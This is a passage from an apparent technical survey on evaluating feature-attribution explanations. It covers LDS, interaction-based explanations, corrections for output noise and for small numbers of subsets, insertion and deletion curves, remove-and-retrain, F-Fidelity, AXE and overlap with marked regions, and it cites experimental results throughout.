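| One or three | 1 |

All of these scores come from counting units. The count is enough in the last row because one unit never suffices and three always do.

Park and colleagues used training subsets of a single size, whereas Cohen-Wang and colleagues kept each sentence with probability ½, so the size varied. With 98 sentences, the number kept has a standard deviation of about 5. Counting the kept sentences therefore helps less than counting does with four units, but it can still raise the score if most sentences push the output in the same direction.

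The best additive attribution also depends on how many features the subsets keep. Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Similarity in Vision–Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions*, keep each feature with probability p and fit a model with single-feature and pairwise terms. They prove that the best additive attribution for such a model gives each feature its own term plus p times the sum of its pairwise terms. In the three-feature model, where features 1 and 2 interact by −1.5, feature 1 gets 3 − 1.5p, which is 2.85 when p is 0.1 and 1.65 when p is 0.9.

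Heidari and colleagues use the same idea to relate three familiar attributions. They start with a feature's average marginal contribution when each of the other features is present with probability p. This average is the leave-one-out effect at p = 1 and the Banzhaf value at p = ½, and averaging it over all p from 0 to 1 gives the Shapley value. For a unit in the four-unit example, the contribution is (1 − p) × (1 − (1 − p)²), because its partner must be absent and at least one unit of the other pair must be present. Leave-one-out therefore gives every unit 0, Banzhaf gives ⅜ and Shapley gives ¼, and all three are correct averages of the same effects.

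Baniecki and colleagues found that the choice of p mattered when they explained the scores of CLIP, a model that rates how well a caption fits an image. Explanations fitted with p = 0.7 identified important parts better when less than half of the input was missing, and those fitted with p = 0.3 did better when more was missing. Their reason to prefer large p is that a mostly masked image is unrecognisable and its caption ambiguous. A published LDS should therefore include the distribution of its ablations.

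### Summed against direct predictions on eight training groups

Heidari and colleagues also measured how much predictive information is lost by summing. They trained a small transformer from scratch on each of the 256 subsets of eight groups of training data. The task was to start from one of 31 numbers, apply three shifts in turn (counting past the last number returns to the first), and give the result. Two groups taught each required shift. As in the four-unit example, groups teaching the same shift were redundant and groups teaching different shifts needed each other. The output was the log-probability of the correct answer.

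They fitted several datamodels to 128 of the 256 outcomes, then tested them on unseen subsets of exactly four groups. For each datamodel, they computed two Spearman correlations with the actual outcomes. The first used the datamodel's predictions for the subsets directly. The second was the LDS of the Shapley values they calculated from the datamodel's predictions.

| Datamodel | Summed Shapley values (LDS) | Direct prediction |
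|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.341 | 0.341 |
| Linear plus all pairs | 0.377 | 0.730 |
| RBF (predicts from the outcomes of similar subsets) | 0.386 | 0.738 |
| Hierarchical tensor network | 0.403 | 0.755 |

The RBF datamodel ranked unseen subsets fairly well, and reducing it to eight numbers cut the correlation roughly in half. The Shapley values don't seem to be a bad choice of eight numbers, since their sums did slightly better than the linear datamodel, whose coefficients were fitted directly. These results are averages over eight sequences of shifts and 20 random draws of the observed subsets, all with one training seed, so they don't show how much the gap would vary if the transformers were retrained.

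The gap appears only if the datamodel has captured the interactions. With twelve groups, the datamodels had 177 outcomes from 4,096 possible subsets, and most of them predicted almost nothing, whether by summed values or directly. RBF reached a correlation of 0.022 by summed values and 0.045 directly. The best direct correlation was 0.164, from another tensor network that reached 0.031 by summed values.

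Input attributions will not always show the same loss, because the researchers designed this task to contain strong interactions, and retraining a model is different from deleting part of its input. Their experiments with prompts are closer to input attribution. They used a frozen language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, put four worked examples from a pool of 500 in each prompt, and predicted the model's loss on the answers. With 800 prompts to fit, the linear predictor's error was 0.285 on school mathematics problems and 0.185 on a coin-flip puzzle. RBF reduced these to 0.265 and 0.168, an improvement of 7 to 9%. In a smaller test with a pool of eight examples, the linear predictor did worse than guessing the mean, while a tensor network removed about half of the squared error. Interactions between parts of a prompt can evidently be mild or severe, so one has to measure them for each task.

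### Scoring interactions between input features

Since 2025, several groups have added interactions to the explanation and tested its predictions on random ablations. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "Her acting never fails to impress". Additive methods credit "never" and "fails" with positive sentiment, although the praise comes from the two words together. SPEX searches for the few interactions that matter without listing every possible one, which would be impossible for inputs of a thousand words.

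They scored each explanation by its R-squared on 10,000 random ablations per input, replacing each masked word or sentence with an "unknown" token. For generated answers, the output was the log-perplexity of the model's original answer. The additive column below is a least-squares fit to random ablations, and the next three allow interactions of up to two, three or four features. A dash means the explanation required too much computation.

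| Input | Additive | Pairs | Triples | Fours | SPEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, 8–15 words | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Film reviews, 1,024–2,047 words | 0.59 | – | – | – | 0.71 |
| Hotpot QA, 8–15 sentences | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Hotpot QA, 64–127 sentences | 0.53 | – | – | – | 0.63 |
| DROP (reading and arithmetic), 32–63 words | 0.29 | 0.53 | – | – | 0.58 |

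Interactions are expected in Hotpot QA because its questions combine several documents. But Trinh and colleagues report LDS values of 0.87 and 0.77 for ContextCite on the same dataset, which look much better than an R-squared of 0.38. Part of the difference is due to scale, since R-squared for a least-squares fit is roughly the square of the Pearson correlation, so 0.38 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.62. The rest could come from Kang and colleagues using a smaller model, using shorter contexts, or masking sentences, whereas ContextCite deletes them. It is therefore unclear from these results how additive the dataset is.

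SHAP did far worse in this test, with an R-squared of −1.09 on the short Hotpot QA inputs and −17.31 on the longest reviews. Kang and colleagues find this unsurprising, since Shapley values are meant to be complete, not to predict random ablations. The Shapley weighting gives the most weight to ablations that remove almost nothing or almost everything, whereas random ablations of a long review nearly always remove about half the words. If the model's output with half the words removed is not midway between its outputs with all the words and with none, the summed attributions can all be wrong by a similar amount, which lowers R-squared sharply but does not affect LDS. Errors in estimating the Shapley values may also have contributed.

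A poor score could also mean that the additive fit had too few ablations. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) separated the two explanations by increasing the number of ablations. The held-out R-squared of an additive LASSO fit levelled off while that of the paper's interaction method kept rising, so more ablations would not have improved the additive fit much. The interaction method fits decision trees to the ablations and extracts the interactions from the trees. It needs about a tenth as many runs of the model as SPEX because interactions among many features usually come with interactions among subsets of those features, which the trees find first.

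The closest relative of LDS is a score from Baniecki and colleagues. They predict the output for a set S of kept features as

base value + sum of the attributions in S + sum of the pairwise interactions within S,

and take the Spearman correlation with the actual outputs. For an explanation without pairwise terms this is ordinary LDS, so additive and pairwise explanations can compete on one scale. They chose ranks over R-squared because many image-attribution methods don't produce numbers in the model's units. On CLIP, the existing methods they compared reached only about 0.5, and their own pairwise explanations did better.

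Pairwise explanations contain many more numbers, however. An image of 196 patches with a 30-token caption has 226 attributions but 25,425 pairs, far more than anyone will read. Comparisons by removal also need to account for how many words are removed, because deleting the top ten pairs can remove twenty words, compared with ten for the top ten single words. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* sets a limit for each input so that explanations made of words, word pairs or pairs of longer spans all mask the same number of tokens.

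### Noise in the outputs

LDS can also be low because the outputs are noisy. In *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse analyse this for retrained models, whose outputs vary with the random starting weights and order of the examples. Researchers want the correlation with the expected output but observe an average over a few retrainings. Write

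- ρ for the Pearson correlation between the summed attributions and the expected outputs,
- R for the number of retrainings per subset (unrelated to R-squared),
- σ_F² for the variance of the expected output from one subset to another,
- σ_ε² for the variance between retrainings on the same subset, averaged over subsets,
- λ = σ_ε² / σ_F² for the ratio of noise to signal.

Averaging R retrainings leaves noise with variance σ_ε²/R, which adds to the variance of the outputs. The noise has nothing to do with the attributions, so the covariance stays the same. Dividing the same covariance by a larger standard deviation gives

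observed correlation = ρ / √(1 + λ/R).

Vary and colleagues measured a median λ of 3.43 for image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. Suppose that an attribution has a true correlation of 0.6. With five retrainings per subset, λ/R is 0.686, and the observed correlation is 0.6 / √1.686 = 0.46. Drawing more subsets doesn't help, because every subset's output has the same amount of noise. The factor varies a lot between settings:

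| Training data and model | λ | Factor for R = 1 | R = 5 | R = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs, ResNet-9 | 3.43 | 0.48 | 0.77 | 0.92 |
| WikiText-2 articles, GPT-2 | 0.39 | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| QNLI question–sentence pairs, BERT | 0.19 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

Park and colleagues used five retrainings for TRAK, so their CIFAR-10 scores are probably about a quarter too low. Their ranking of methods should mostly hold, because the reduction depends on the outputs and not on the attributions. Comparing CIFAR-10 scores with QNLI scores is riskier.

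The remedy goes back to Charles Spearman's 1904 paper on correlation. One estimates σ_ε² from the spread between retrainings on the same subset, which requires at least two retrainings per subset, and subtracts σ_ε²/R from the variance of the averaged outputs before computing the correlation. The formula applies to Pearson correlation, and Vary and colleagues convert the result to Spearman by assuming that sums and outputs follow a joint normal distribution. In 220 settings, the average error of this conversion was below 0.006.

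The correction can also predict the score that a study with five retrainings would have reported. On the three datasets, two retrainings per subset were enough to reproduce that score as accurately as the usual procedure, with two to five times fewer retrainings in total.

### Too few subsets

Spearman correlation has a further bias when there are few subsets, even without noise. A subset's rank is the number of other subsets it exceeds. Computing the correlation means multiplying each subset's rank by sum with its rank by output, so each term in the product combines a comparison by sum with a comparison by output. With m subsets, one in m − 1 of these terms uses the same other subset for both comparisons. Those terms measure Kendall's τ instead, which is the probability that two random subsets have the same order by sum and by output, minus the probability that they have opposite orders.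 They matter when m is small because they are then a larger share of the total.

Let ρₛ be the Spearman correlation that an unlimited number of subsets would give. The average result from m subsets is too high by

3(τ − ρₛ) / (m + 1),

which is usually negative for a positive correlation, because τ tends to be the smaller of the two. If ρₛ is 0.6 and τ is 0.42, ten subsets give 0.551 on average and 100 subsets give 0.595. To remove the bias, Vary and colleagues use an estimator that Wassily Hoeffding published in 1948:

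corrected score = [ (m + 1) × sample Spearman − 3 × sample τ ] / (m − 2).

For ten subsets with the average values above, the formula gives (11 × 0.551 − 3 × 0.42) / 8 = 0.60. The derivation assumes at least three independently drawn subsets and no ties, so it doesn't apply to the four-unit example, where almost everything is tied.

On CIFAR-10, TRAK's corrected score from 32 subsets was as accurate as the uncorrected score from 96, judged against the result for 300. Even with four subsets, the typical error was only 3.2%. But these scores are averages over 2,000 test photographs, and averaging cancels much of the random error but not the bias. For a single input, the random error is much larger than the bias. By a standard approximation, a Spearman correlation of 0.6 from 32 ablations has a standard error of about 0.13 and a bias under 0.02. The correction is therefore worth making for a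 benchmark average, but checking a single explanation takes more ablations.

### Which errors remain when the model is fixed

Most input attribution avoids retraining noise because the model is fixed. If the model has no random components, it gives the same output each time it runs on the same ablated input, apart from tiny rounding differences. So σ_ε² and λ are both 0, and one run per ablation is enough.

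Language models meet this condition if researchers score a fixed response, as ContextCite, SPEX and *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) do. The last of these feeds the original response's tokens back to the model and records the log-probability of each. Kang and colleagues met the condition even with GPT-4o mini, a closed OpenAI model, by asking a true-or-false question and subtracting the log-probability of "False" from that of "True".

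The finite-subset bias remains, since it comes from the ranks. The random choice of ablations also still matters, and so does any randomness in the attribution method, such as the ablations that LIME draws for its fit. Vary and colleagues find that randomness in the attribution method shrinks the correlation in the same way, by a factor of about 1/√(1 + c/E), where c is the attribution's own noise-to-signal ratio and E is the number of independent attributions averaged. For some methods, two independent attributions were enough to predict the LDS of much larger averages to within 0.01.

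Output noise returns when the model writes a new answer for every ablation, which is necessary if a provider reveals only text. Suppose the output is whether the new answer is correct, and the probability of a correct answer has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2 across ablations. Then σ_F² is 0.04 and the noise variance from drawing a single answer is 0.21, so λ is 5.25. One answer per ablation multiplies the correlation by 0.4. Ten answers per ablation raise the factor to 0.81 but take ten times as many runs.

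Random fill-in values also add noise if the attribution concerns the average output over many of them. The €320,000 in the apartment example came from one such draw. In this case, R is the number of draws per ablation, and repeating some ablations with new draws gives an estimate of λ. Using one fixed set of fill-in values for every ablation removes this noise, but the score then applies only to that reference input.

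## Removing features in order of importance and measuring the area under the curve

To compute LDS, researchers remove random sets of features. In insertion and deletion tests, the attribution itself determines the order of removal, and the score reflects how fast the model's output changes. A deletion test has five steps:

1. Rank the features from the highest attribution to the lowest.
2. Run the model on the full input and record its output, such as the probability of the predicted class.
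3. Move the top feature to its reference value and record the output again.
4. Continue down the ranking until only the reference input is left.
5. Plot the outputs against the share of features removed, and measure the area under the curve.

An insertion test starts from the reference input and restores the features in the same order. With a good ranking, the output drops sharply early in the deletion test, so the area under the curve is small, and recovers early in the insertion test, so the area is large.

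*Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (Hama, Mase and Owen, 2022) describes how Samek and colleagues compared attributions for photographs in 2016 by removing blocks of pixels in order of importance. They replaced each 9 × 9 block with random noise, stopped after 100 blocks (about a sixth of the pixels) and averaged the curves over many images. In 2018 Petsiuk, Das and Saenko removed all the pixels, added the insertion test and scored each curve by the area under it.

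In classifier evaluation, "area under the curve" (AUC) usually means the area under the ROC curve, but attribution papers use the term for the area under a removal curve. An ROC curve plots the share of relevant items above a threshold against the share of irrelevant items above it, so it requires labeled items, and a random ranking scores 0.5 on average. The area under a removal curve is the model's average output over the whole removal. Computing it requires no labels, but a random ranking's score depends on the model and the input, so one has to measure it.

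Papers differ on whether a larger or smaller area is better. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) removes 5% of the tokens at a time and records how often the predicted class flips. *DEX-AR* (2026), which explains models that write text about images, records perplexity, which is high when the model gives the text a low probability. Removing important features raises both quantities, so a larger area under the deletion curve is better in these two papers.

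### When the Shapley order is the best order

Hama and colleagues worked out which order gives the largest insertion area. For n features, they define the area as the sum of the n + 1 outputs along the curve. The area under straight lines joining the points equals this sum minus half of the first output and half of the last. Those two outputs are the same for every order, so both definitions give the same differences between orders.

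In an additive model with n features, the feature added in position j contributes its effect to n − j + 1 of the outputs used to compute the area under the curve. The area is therefore largest when the features with the largest effects are added first. These effects are also the Shapley values, so ordering features by Shapley value maximises the area.

The same holds for any increasing function of an additive model. Logistic regression, for example, adds up the features' effects and converts the sum to a probability. The conversion creates interactions of every order, but a larger sum always means a higher probability. The j features with the largest effects therefore give a higher output than any other j features, so the curve is as high as possible at every step. Integrated gradients also ranks the features in this order if the function is differentiable.

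Other interactions can change the best order. Suppose we expand the output into terms again, with a coefficient Δᵤ for each set of features u. An interaction takes effect only when its last member enters, so

insertion area = Σ over all sets u of (n + 1 − position of the last member of u) × Δᵤ,

where the constant term has position 0. In the three-feature model, features 1 and 2 interact by −1.5. The order 1, 2, 3 gives 3·3 + 2·2 + 1·1 − 2·1.5 = 11, and the order 1, 3, 2 gives 3·3 + 2·1 + 1·2 − 1·1.5 = 11.5. The table lists all six orders:

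| Order | Outputs as features enter | Insertion area | Outputs as features leave | Deletion area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 0, 3, 3.5, 4.5 | 11 | 4.5, 3, 1, 0 | 8.5 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 0, 3, 4, 4.5 | 11.5 | 4.5, 3, 2, 0 | 9.5 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 0, 2, 3.5, 4.5 | 10 | 4.5, 4, 1, 0 | 9.5 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 0, 2, 3, 4.5 | 9.5 | 4.5, 4, 3, 0 | 11.5 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 0, 1, 4, 4.5 | 9.5 | 4.5, 3.5, 2, 0 | 10 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 0, 1, 3, 4.5 | 8.5 | 4.5, 3.5, 3, 0 | 11 |

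Ranking the features by their Shapley values of 2.25, 1.25 and 1 gives the order 1, 2, 3, but the order 1, 3, 2 has a larger insertion area because, once feature 1 is present, feature 2 adds only 0.5 and feature 3 adds 1. Hama and colleagues constructed this example with a general interaction A between features 1 and 2. Feature 2 has a larger Shapley value than feature 3 if A is above −2, but moving feature 3 ahead of feature 2 increases the insertion area if A is below −1, so the two criteria conflict for any A between −2 and −1.

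The Shapley order has the smallest deletion area, where lower is better. Removing feature 1 first also removes the negative interaction, so feature 2 then contributes its full 2 and should be removed next. Two papers could therefore rank the same two attributions in opposite orders if one reported only insertion and the other only deletion.

### The area above a straight line

When an image classifier is confident, its output usually falls from near 1 to near 0 during deletion. A regression model may predict similar values for the input and the reference, and its output may rise and fall several times in between. Hama and colleagues therefore draw a straight line from the first output to the last and measure the area between the curve and the line:

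area above the line = insertion area − (n + 1)/2 × (first output + last output).

In the small model, the line has an area of 2 × 4.5 = 9, which leaves 2 for the order 1, 2, 3 and 2.5 for the order 1, 3, 2. The deletion test measures the area below the line, so a larger number is better in both tests.

Random orders average zero on this scale if the model is additive, but interactions shift the average. The six insertion areas in the table average 10, which is 1 above the line, because redundant features contribute most when they enter early. The deletion areas also average 10, which counts as −1. These two shifts always cancel, so the paper suggests adding the insertion and deletion scores if they disagree. The Shapley order then gets 2 + 0.5 = 2.5, and the order 1, 3, 2 gets 2.5 − 0.5 = 2.

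They compared six attribution methods in this way on two neural networks. One network predicts house prices in Bangalore from 38 features, most of them yes-or-no. The other predicts the invariant mass of a pair of electrons in collisions at CERN from 16 features, such as energy and momentum. The reference was always another real record. They chose the one whose prediction differed most from among the 20 most similar records that differed in enough features (at least 12 for the houses and all 16 for the collisions).

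The table shows mean areas over 391 houses (in units of 10 million rupees) and over 2,000 collisions (in gigaelectronvolts, GeV). Kernel SHAP computes or estimates Shapley values, and DeepLIFT is roughly integrated gradients with a single step.

| Method | Houses, insertion | Houses, deletion | Collisions, insertion | Collisions, deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel SHAP | 0.628 | 0.423 | 18.5 | 16.8 |
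| Integrated gradients | 0.572 | 0.422 | 18.3 | 16.3 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.548 | 0.425 | 18.1 | 16.6 |
| LIME | 0.499 | 0.395 | 17.3 | 15.8 |
| Input × gradient | 0.206 | 0.185 | 7.6 | 7.9 |
| Plain gradient | −0.093 | −0.098 | −1.3 | 0.2 |
| Random order | −0.020 | −0.023 | −0.4 | −0.3 |

Kernel SHAP came first in three columns and nearly tied for first in the other, although no theorem guarantees this for networks with interactions. Its area of 18.5 GeV over 16 features means the insertion curve ran about 1.2 GeV above the line on average.

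Integrated gradients came close to Kernel SHAP with much less computation, using 500 points along a line for each house instead of 120,000 samples. It trailed by 0.057 on insertion (standard error 0.007) and by 0.001 on deletion. The plain gradient and input × gradient ignore the reference record, which puts them at a disadvantage in a test that moves features towards that record.

### Magnitudes, ties and sets outside the order

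The test uses only the order of the attributions, so attributions of 2.25, 1.25 and 1 get the same removal-curve area as attributions of 100, 2 and 1. This makes the test suitable for attention weights and gradient norms, but a good area doesn't show that an attribution of €30,000 is close to the right amount.

Each curve also covers only n + 1 of the 2ⁿ possible sets. For a prompt of 98 sentences, that is 99 sets out of about 3 × 10²⁹. A Shapley value uses all of these sets, while the curve includes only one marginal contribution per feature. In the small model, inserting the features in the order 1, 2, 3 never tests the set {1, 3}, which is one of the sets where the summed Shapley values are off by 0.75.

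Ties are a smaller problem, but they can matter a lot for models with few features. In the earlier four-unit example, where the output needs a unit from each pair (1 or 2, and 3 or 4), all the Shapley values are equal. Breaking the tie as 1, 3, 2, 4 gives outputs of 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 and an insertion area of 3, while breaking it as 1, 2, 3, 4 gives an area of 2. Averaging over several random tie-breaks avoids this.

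### How the reference input changes the scores

Hama and colleagues also scored one attribution for a photograph of an albatross four times. They changed only the image that supplied the replacement pixels:

| Reference image | Deletion area (lower is better) | Insertion area (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Blurred photograph | 0.981 | 0.740 |
| Mean colour | 0.663 | 0.187 |
| White | 0.366 | 0.175 |
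| Black | 0.270 | 0.201 |

The blurred photograph gives the best insertion score and the worst deletion score, evidently because the classifier still recognises the bird in it. Petsiuk and colleagues used a plain colour for deletion but a blurred image for insertion. They worried that an oval patch of real pixels on a grey background could lead a classifier to predict something like "balloon".

The reference can also change which method scores best. When Hama and colleagues used the average of all collisions as the reference instead of a similar real collision, LIME's insertion area fell from 17.3 to 11.9 GeV. The area for input × gradient rose from 7.6 to 21.6 GeV, moving it from fifth place to second. The new reference probably suited input × gradient because the method implicitly compares the input with zero, and the researchers had scaled the data so that the average was zero. The average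 collision is also physically impossible, because its particles have almost no electric charge.

Mixing two real records causes a similar problem. Only 8 of the 16 collision features are independent, and the other 8 are calculated from them. A record that combines features from two collisions usually violates the formulas that relate them. When collisions were paired at random, one insertion area exceeded 150 GeV because the network gave an extreme output for such a mixture.

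*Back to the Baseline* reports the same sensitivity in a larger test of more than 15 attribution methods on over 2,000 photographs. The deletion ranking of the methods changed with the reference, and the paper's proofs for linear models explain why. Suppose a model multiplies two pixels, with values 10 and 2, by weights of 1 and 3. Setting the pixels to zero changes the output by 10 and 6, so the first pixel matters more. Adding noise with a mean of 0.5 changes it by 0.5 and 1.5 on average, so the second matters more. The best ranking therefore comes from the gradient times the input when pixels are set to zero, but from the plain gradient when noise is added.

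The insertion rankings were more stable, but this may reflect the starting point shared by all insertion tests more than faithfulness. Each test begins with an almost empty image, so a method scores well if its top pixels quickly make the image look normal to the network. The distance from each altered image to the nearest training image was measured in the network's internal representation. On average, 80% of the insertion score came from images far outside the training data, whereas most of the deletion score came from images close to it.

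None of the existing references tested escaped the trade-off between removing information and keeping images natural. Filling the gaps with a generative model doesn't solve the problem. If a classifier recognises a husky by the snow behind it, the generative model will replace the snow with more snow, and the evidence stays in the image. The proposed alternative is to optimise an image until the output of the network's second-to-last layer is close to zero, which gives a separate reference for each network. This improved the trade-off, although the resulting image is empty only for that network.

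For tabular data, Sarpong and Commey also describe averaging the model's output over the missing features, given the values of those still present. This method respects correlations between features but requires estimating many conditional averages. It also changes what an attribution means. If the model ignores a feature that is correlated with one it uses, revealing the ignored feature still changes the average output.

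Unnatural inputs matter even more when developers optimise for the test. *Learn to Rank* (2026) trains a network to produce attributions using smooth versions of the deletion and insertion scores as the training objective, so we should expect it to score well on those tests. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) also optimises the insertion curve directly, and reports that black inputs with no content can produce high confidence. A high insertion area can therefore come from pixels that trigger a class in a mostly empty image but contribute little to the prediction for the whole photograph.

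### Retraining the model on what is left

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) introduced remove-and-retrain (ROAR), a test that deals with unnatural inputs by including them in the training data. ROAR computes an attribution for every training and test image, replaces the highest-ranked 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of pixels in each image with the mean colour, and trains a new model from scratch on the altered images. The more test accuracy drops, the better the attributions are rated.

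Removing pixels at random shows why retraining is needed. With 90% of the pixels gone, the original ImageNet classifier's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, but a retrained one still reached 63.53%. Most of the original drop therefore came from the images being unlike those the classifier was trained on, rather than from missing information.

They also built an artificial dataset with 16 features, of which only four were informative, and tested a ranking that put those four last. When they removed features in that order without retraining the model, accuracy fell quickly, as if the ranking were good. When they did retrain it, accuracy stayed level until 75% of the features were gone and they began removing the informative ones.

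On three image datasets, plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than random rankings under ROAR. Two methods that combine many noisy copies of the gradient, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, did far better. The study required training five models on each of 540 altered datasets, so few researchers could repeat it for a new method.

ROAR resembles a common test of feature selection, which trains a model on fewer features and measures how much accuracy remains. Hooker and colleagues cite recursive feature elimination, which repeatedly retrains a model and discards its least important features. But feature selection normally keeps the same features for every example, whereas ROAR removes different pixels from each image.

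Retraining also changes what the metric measures. Suppose two sensors always give the same reading and a model uses only the first. An attribution that gives the first sensor all the credit is correct, but when that sensor is removed, the retrained model can learn to use the second, and accuracy doesn't drop. ROAR measures whether the remaining features still contain the information needed for the prediction, which is useful for deciding what data to collect, while deletion measures what the existing model does without the feature.

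Hama and colleagues saw this difference when they ran ROAR with Kernel SHAP and integrated gradients, both of which had done well on the area tests. The error rose almost in a straight line as they removed features, so features near the top of the ranking seemed to matter no more than those near the bottom. They suggest that combinations of other features may have replaced the missing ones, which is plausible for the collision data, where half of the features can be derived from the rest.

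Rong and colleagues showed in 2022 that the shape of the removed region can reveal the class, as a bird-shaped hole might, so accuracy can stay high even after the important pixels are removed. Their alternative, ROAD, fills in the pixels so that the hole is harder to detect.

Another problem is that accuracy after retraining depends on how the removed pixels are arranged. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) removed half of the pixels from bird photographs without using a model to choose them. Accuracy after retraining was 71% when the removed pixels were scattered and 28% when they formed one rectangle. Neighbouring pixels carry similar information, so scattered gaps are easy to fill in.

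An attribution can therefore improve its ROAR score by becoming blurrier. Song and colleagues smoothed attribution maps with a standard blur, which cannot add information about the model. Accuracy fell, which counts as a better score, in 76 of 81 comparisons with ROAR and 78 of 81 with ROAD. Across unprocessed maps, total variation, a measure of patchiness, explained 82% to 95% of the variance in accuracy, and they recommend reporting it alongside the score. Hooker and colleagues had noticed that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad tended to remove whole objects while other methods removed scattered pixels, so part of these two methods' advantage may come from the shape of the regions they remove.

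### Fine-tuning once on random gaps

*F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024; appeared at a 2025 conference) also gets the model used to gaps, but without using the attributions. It fine-tunes the model once on inputs with random parts missing, up to a fixed share such as a tenth. To test an attribution, it removes a random portion of the top features, never more than that share of the whole input, and measures the drop in accuracy. It uses the same fine-tuned model for every attribution method, and because the training gaps were random, the model could not learn anything about the class from their shape.

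To check the metric against a known ranking, they took one attribution method and made five worse versions by replacing more and more of it with noise. The table shows the Spearman correlation between the known ranking and each metric's ranking, with signs arranged so that 1 is a perfect match and −1 is the exact reverse. R-Fidelity also removes random portions but skips the fine-tuning.

| Attribution method and dataset | Plain removal | ROAR | R-Fidelity | F-Fidelity |
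|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad-Squared, CIFAR-100 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Grad-CAM, CIFAR-100 | −0.81 | −0.99 | −0.20 | 0.60 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared, Tiny ImageNet | 0.69 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Grad-CAM, Tiny ImageNet | 0.97 | −0.63 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

On CIFAR-100, plain removal and ROAR ranked the noisier versions of Grad-CAM, which highlights broad regions of a photograph, above the cleaner ones. Blurriness doesn't explain this reversal, because noise turns broad regions into scattered pixels, which Song and colleagues' results suggest should do worse under ROAR. All four metrics recovered the correct order on both datasets when they removed the least important features first.

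Partial removal accounts for much of the improvement, since R-Fidelity matches F-Fidelity in three of the four rows. The correlations are also coarse because there are only six versions to rank. The check also depends on the original attribution being good enough for noise to make it worse, a reasonable assumption that the check cannot confirm.

Fine-tuning still changes the model, though less than training from scratch. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) avoids this problem by fine-tuning a language model on masked text before deployment, so the evaluated model is the same one people use. This did not lower its performance on any of 16 datasets. But the method requires control over training, so somebody auditing a finished model can't use it.

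### Scoring with similar records instead of altered ones

Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, avoid altered inputs altogether. Their metric, AXE, measures how well the features that an explanation ranks highest predict the model's output on real data. It works on tables and models with yes-or-no outputs:

1. Take the n features with the largest attributions, ignoring their signs.
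2. Find the k records in the dataset that are most similar to the input on those features alone.
3. Predict the model's output for the input from its outputs for these neighbours.
4. Repeat this for every input, with its own top features, and report how often the prediction is right.

Repeating the procedure for every n and taking the area under the resulting curve gives a score that depends on the whole ranking.

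In one illustration, the data form four clusters at the corners of a square, and the model uses only the horizontal position. If an explanation identifies that feature, all the neighbours have the right output and the score is close to 1. If it identifies the vertical position instead, the neighbours come from both the left and right clusters and the score is about 0.5.

"Without ground truth" means that AXE doesn't require a list of correct attributions. Insertion and deletion don't require one either, but they require the model's outputs on artificial inputs, and Rawal and colleagues argue that a metric shouldn't depend on those outputs. Their main evidence comes from an attack that makes a discriminatory model look fair. The attacked models base their predictions on a protected attribute such as race or gender for real records, but on a harmless feature for the artificial inputs that LIME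 or SHAP produce.

The researchers compared explanations that correctly named the protected attribute with explanations that named a harmless one, in ten set-ups across three datasets on credit and crime. The correct explanations scored higher on AXE in all ten set-ups, on a metric that adds noise to the top features and measures the change in output in seven, and on a metric that adds noise to the remaining features in three. For one credit model, one of the noise metrics gave the harmless feature 0.148 and the protected one 0.032, while AXE gave them 0.68 and 1.00.

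These conditions favour AXE, because the models depended on a single feature that the harmless features did not closely track. AXE measures whether a feature predicts the output, and a feature can do that without affecting it. If a lender's model used only income, and postcode closely followed income, an explanation that named postcode would score almost as well as one that named income. A deletion test would separate the two, since changing the postcode alone would not change the model's output.

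## Comparing attributions with marked regions, words or planted features

Many studies score attributions by comparing them with features that somebody has marked as relevant, such as the pixels inside a box around a dog, the words a reader underlined in a review, or the places where people looked. This doesn't require running the model again. Most of the measures come from object detection and information retrieval.

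On its own, comparing attributions with marked regions, words or planted features measures plausibility. It measures faithfulness only if the model depends on the marked features, which has to be shown with separate evidence.

### Overlap with a marked region

Three measures are common for images:

- Pointing game: check whether the pixel with the highest attribution lies inside the marked region. The score is the share of images in which it does.
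- Inside share: add up the absolute attributions inside the region and divide by the sum over the whole image. Papers also call this relevance mass accuracy or importance mass.
- Intersection over union (IoU): turn the attribution into a set of selected pixels, then divide the number of pixels that are in both the selection and the region by the number that are in at least one of them.

A uniform attribution, which gives every pixel the same value, has an inside share equal to the fraction of the image that the region covers. If a box covers 40% of a photograph, the share is 0.4, although the attribution contains no information. A published share therefore means little without the average size of the regions. Dividing the share by the fraction covered gives a ratio that is 1 for a uniform attribution and a box of any size.

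IoU requires a rule for selecting pixels, or points in a signal. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Uncertainty-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, select as many of the highest-ranked points as the marked region contains. They explained networks that classify 15 kinds of disturbance in power-grid voltage, using simulated recordings in which the position of each disturbance is known. With this rule, a random ranking gets an IoU of about p/(2 − p) when the region covers a share p of the input, which is 0.82 for p = 0.9. Eight of the 15 disturbances covered most of the recording, and almost every method reached about 0.997 on them.

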